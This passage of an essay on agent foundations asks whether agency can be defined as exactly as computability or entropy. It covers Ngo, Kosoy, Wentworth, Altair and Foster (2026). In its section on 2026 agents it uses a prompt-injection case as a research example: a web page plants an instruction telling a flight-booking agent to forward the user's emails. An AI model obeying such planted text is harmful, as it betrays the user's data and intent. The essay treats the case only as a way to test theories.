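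Only one formula meets these requirements, apart from the choice of unit. Picking one of eight equally likely outcomes amounts to making three successive choices between two equally likely options, so it must have three times the uncertainty of one such choice. By the same reasoning, the uncertainty of n equally likely outcomes is proportional to log n. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit.

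For unequal probabilities, imagine six cards, of which three are red, two blue and one green. Someone draws a card, and we learn first its colour and then which card of that colour it is. The third requirement gives:

log₂6 = H(colour) + (1/2 × log₂3) + (1/3 × log₂2) + (1/6 × log₂1)

So the uncertainty about the colour is about 1.46 bits. Shannon called this quantity entropy, and its general formula is H = −(sum of p × log₂p).

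Shannon wrote that the concept's real justification lay in its implications, not in this derivation. For example, suppose we want to record the colours of many cards, returning each card before the next draw. The code 0 for red, 10 for blue and 11 for green uses an average of 1.5 digits per card. Coding long runs of cards together brings the average as close to 1.46 as we like, but no code that can always be decoded correctly goes below it. Shannon also proved that a noisy telephone line can carry messages with as few errors as we like at any rate below a maximum, which the same measure determines. Many engineers had expected that reducing errors would always require slower transmission.

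However, the requirements do not capture everything people mean by uncertainty. Suppose a system issues the password "password" half the time, and otherwise picks one at random from 2¹⁰⁰ others. The entropy is (1/2 × 1) + (1/2 × 101) = 51 bits, the same as for a random choice among about two million billion passwords. Yet a thief who tries "password" first will be right half the time. Shannon's third requirement suits someone who has to record outcomes rather than a thief trying to guess one. For guessing, cryptographers use min-entropy, which depends only on the most likely outcome and is 1 bit here.

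### An obvious principle that was false

Intuitive requirements can also turn out to be inconsistent. In the late nineteenth century, Gottlob Frege tried to derive arithmetic from logic. His system implied a principle, now the standard example of "naive" set theory, that for any condition there is a set of exactly the things that meet it. The principle seems obvious, and it works for the sets of numbers and points that mathematicians ordinarily use.

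In 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to Frege about the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. If this set is a member of itself, then it isn't, and if it isn't, then it is. The principle that every condition defines a set is therefore false, although checking it against ordinary examples would not have revealed this. In 1908 Ernst Zermelo replaced it with an axiom that lets a condition only select members from a set we already have. Mathematicians trust the newer axioms partly because they support nearly all of ordinary mathematics and nobody has derived a contradiction from them in over a century.

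Church had a similar experience. The lambda calculus was originally part of a larger system of logic, which Kleene and J. B. Rosser proved inconsistent in the mid-1930s. Church kept the part about functions, which became the theory of computation that Gödel at first rejected. So a concept can survive an inconsistency, and Frege's principle was at least exact enough to refute.

Computability and entropy both did well by Carnap's standard of fruitfulness, since each led to important theorems that its inventor had not used in choosing the definition. Logical induction has less of this support, because its developers knew the main desiderata beforehand. Church, Gödel and Turing started from different ideas and arrived at the same functions. Decision theory compares less well, because EDT, CDT and FDT are exact answers to one informal question but give different results.

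### Momentum or fitness?

Researchers disagree about whether agency will ever have a definition like Turing's. In September 2018 Richard Ngo, who works on AI safety, introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" for a mindset in which "reasoning and intelligence are more like momentum than like fitness" (quoted in *Something like realism about rationality*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki). Momentum is mass times velocity, so two numbers are enough to calculate it. An organism's evolutionary fitness is roughly the number of descendants it can be expected to have. No short formula gives fitness from a few traits, because it depends on the whole organism and its surroundings, so thick fur that helps in Norway would do harm in the Sahara.

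Ngo thought intelligence was more like fitness, so he was sceptical that there is an ideal decision theory, or a single correct credence for a reasoner with limited computing time.

Kosoy replied that biologists have an exact theory of fitness, even though they can't calculate a given animal's fitness from first principles. For instance, if 10% of a population carries a gene, carriers leave 1.1 times as many offspring as the others, and offspring inherit their parent's version of the gene, then the next generation's share is 0.11 ÷ (0.11 + 0.9), or about 10.9%. Kosoy also compared human intelligence to the coastline of Africa. We don't expect a simple equation for the shape of one continent, but we do expect a fairly simple theory of how continents form. Similarly, a theory could describe possible minds in general without describing the quirks of ours.

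Demski thought rationality was probably closer to fitness than to momentum, but he denied that this choice was the real disagreement. He wanted a theory of rationality for the same reason that biologists needed a theory of evolution. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, answered that an imprecise theory would help only with questions close to it. Evolution explains why overusing antibiotics makes them less effective, but someone who wants to know how an antidepressant works should study what it does in the body. Programmers can build a search engine without thinking about transistors because each layer of a computer behaves almost exactly as the layer above requires. Shah doubted that a theory of rationality would be precise enough to support a layer about machine learning, and then another about advanced AI on top of that.

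*Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs* (Rice and Manheim 2022) separates four reasons for the research, which helps to explain why the two sides talk past each other. The research might produce useful insights along the way, or make researchers less confused about agents even without a precise theory. It might also show how to build at least one system that people understand, or let them predict the behaviour of any AI system they are given. Shah's objection is much stronger against the last two aims than against the first two.

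The fourth aim is the most ambitious. John Wentworth, a researcher in agent foundations, told riceissa, who wrote *Plausible cases for HRAD work* (2020), an earlier version of the same analysis, that he was mainly working towards this aim and thought it achievable. Kosoy considered it too ambitious, citing a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved using the definition of computability. Rice showed that no program can take an arbitrary program and always determine whether its behaviour has some given property, unless every program has the property or none does. Kosoy concluded that a theory would need to assume something about how the agent was designed. This seems right if the predictions must never fail, though a theory could still be useful if it worked for the agents people build.

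Ngo later gave a different version of his doubt, arguing that fitness is a good concept but "perfect fitness" makes little sense, and that the same may be true of perfect rationality. The results about AIXI support this worry, since which agent counts as perfectly intelligent depends on an arbitrary choice of machine. Demski replied that the worry applies less to logical induction, because it describes how a reasoner improves with limited resources. Ngo has since written, in a comment on a 2025 essay by Alex Altair, that he now basically endorses something very close to the view he had named and criticized.

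### Definitions that survive pressure

Wentworth has argued that safety requires exact concepts because powerful systems search for ways to satisfy whatever measure people give them. An approximate measure may work well until a system optimizes it, and the right definition is one that keeps working under that optimization.

One of Wentworth's examples is hiding information. Suppose a secret number X is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, and a device leaks a signal Y. A designer who wants the signal to reveal nothing might require X and Y to have zero correlation. The signal Y = X² passes this test, because positive and negative values of X cancel out. But a spy who sees Y learns whether X is 0. A better measure, from Shannon's theory, is mutual information, the average amount by which seeing Y reduces uncertainty about X. Here it is about 0.92 bits. If the mutual information is zero, X and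 Y are independent, so no analysis of Y can help the spy.

This is a good argument for looking beyond examples. A designer who tested only signals that rise or fall steadily with X would never notice the flaw in correlation. But the right definition still depends on the purpose. A designer who had to reach 50 bits of entropy could choose the password system described earlier, which a thief can break with one guess half the time. Limiting mutual information also protects only against leaks through the signal Y, so a spy might learn X from the device's power use instead. To show that a definition of agency would hold up under similar optimization, Wentworth would need theorems about what an optimizer could do to it and some reason to think that the model included everything the optimizer could use.

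### Does the field need experiments?

In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, gave the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's research programme about a 20% chance of significantly helping researchers to build safe advanced systems, if the research reached maturity and people did little other work on aligning AI. He lowered this to about 10% to allow for other promising approaches. He had found no case in which a complete set of axioms for an AI system had helped anyone to fix or design a real one. Two accomplished researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but he considered this much weaker support. Much of his remaining hope for the programme came from the possibility that advanced AI would not resemble the machine learning of 2017.

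Altair takes a different view of the lack of practical results. *Agent foundations* (Altair 2025) describes the field as not quite mathematics and not quite science, because its researchers want to understand something in the real world but work almost entirely by proving theorems and thinking hard. Altair finds it hard to see how an experiment would help, because he thinks researchers already have enough information about agents but haven't yet understood it. He compares this to the theory of computability. Archimedes could not have discovered it, since nothing in his life would have suggested a computing machine, but people in Charles Babbage's time could have worked it out without knowing anything about transistors.

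Critics responded that this comparison selects a success, because people remember the elegant mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the much larger amount that did not. Computation may also be unusually easy to define, and Altair's argument assumes that agency is similar. One defender answered that most experiments lead nowhere too, and that thought experiments gave us relativity and Erwin Schrödinger's prediction that genes would be stored in an irregular crystal. The original critic replied that scientists later tested those ideas. Both points about selection are fair. A list of famous successes can show that reflection sometimes works, but estimating how often it works would require counting the failures too.

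Altair also said that Turing was trying to understand computation so that people could build better computers. Commenters pointed out that Turing was trying to solve Hilbert's problem. This weakens Altair's account of Turing's motives but strengthens the evidence for Turing's concept, because his definition proved useful for something he hadn't designed it for.

The critic's harder question for Altair was why a theory of agents should not already apply to people and existing AI models, for example by showing which parts of human thought an agent model describes well and which badly. If the theory does not apply to either, it is unclear why it should apply to the first powerful systems. Altair answered that after a little more than three years he did not yet have a theory to test, and that he would look for ways to apply it once he did. This is reasonable for one researcher at an early stage,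 but less reassuring about a field whose best-known programme began in 2014.

Another commenter said the field's ideas had inspired a prediction that language models would imitate Solomonoff's prior fairly well without special training, and reported that they do. Sterkenburg's objection limits what this shows, because nearly any predictor approximates the prior for some choice of machine. The same commenter cited Peter Bloem's finding that training a model on data from a process like Solomonoff's improves its later predictions of ordinary text. This is better evidence because the training could have failed to improve them.

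### What the agents of 2026 change

Altair did not experiment on AI systems because powerful agents did not exist and the models of the time did not display what he was trying to understand. The second reason is much weaker now. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) describes AI systems that run for long periods, choose their own steps towards a goal, and use tools that nobody fully modelled for them in advance. He distinguishes agents from processes ("a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal") and proposes making agency a basic concept of computer science.

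Foster argues that recurring failures of these systems, such as using far too many resources or following instructions an attacker has planted, come from gaps in the concepts engineers use. Researchers could test a theory of agency on such failures. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a cheap flight, and a web page contains an instruction to forward the user's emails instead. If the agent obeys, one could say that its goal has changed, that it is wrong about what the user wants, or that it never had a stable goal. These descriptions predict different behaviour when the agent leaves the page, so researchers can compare them by experiment. They can also run many copies of one agent, which makes the prisoner's dilemma between copies a practical question.

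This supports the view of Altair's critics that experiments are relevant, but it doesn't show that experiments will produce the right definition. Turing had seen plenty of people calculate, and he needed to notice which features of their work mattered. Altair can also say that more powerful agents may differ from today's. But companies have used machine learning to build useful agents without a mathematical theory of agency, and Dewey thought the theory would be least likely to apply if that happened. Such a theory may still be needed to make more capable agents safe.

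### Explaining behaviour without guiding it

Most of this dispute rests on the assumption that an ideal agent is something to build or imitate. Weatherson (2024), in *The End of Decision Theory*, rejects that assumption for people. He takes decision theory to describe what someone with our information and preferences would do if they could calculate without limit. Such a person is a poor role model, since much of what they do makes sense only because they lack our limits.

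For example, someone with unlimited computing power could compare 300 phone contracts instantly and pick the best. A real person who tried this might spend a weekend to save a few dollars, and would do better to take the first decent offer. But the ideal can help explain why two petrol stations on the same corner charge nearly the same price. Few drivers calculate expected utilities, but enough of them notice a large price difference that the more expensive station loses customers. Weatherson thinks decision theory is useful in cases like this, where the differences between real people and ideal ones are small enough to ignore.

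On this view, a theory can gain support by helping social scientists explain behaviour, which does not require intuitions about what people ought to do. But the view gives little help to someone choosing between one box and two, or to a designer deciding how an AI agent should choose. The view also limits how far the ideal can explain the agents Foster describes, since he defines them as pursuing goals with bounded resources. An agent that stops searching because it has used up its computing budget behaves in a way an ideal decider never would.
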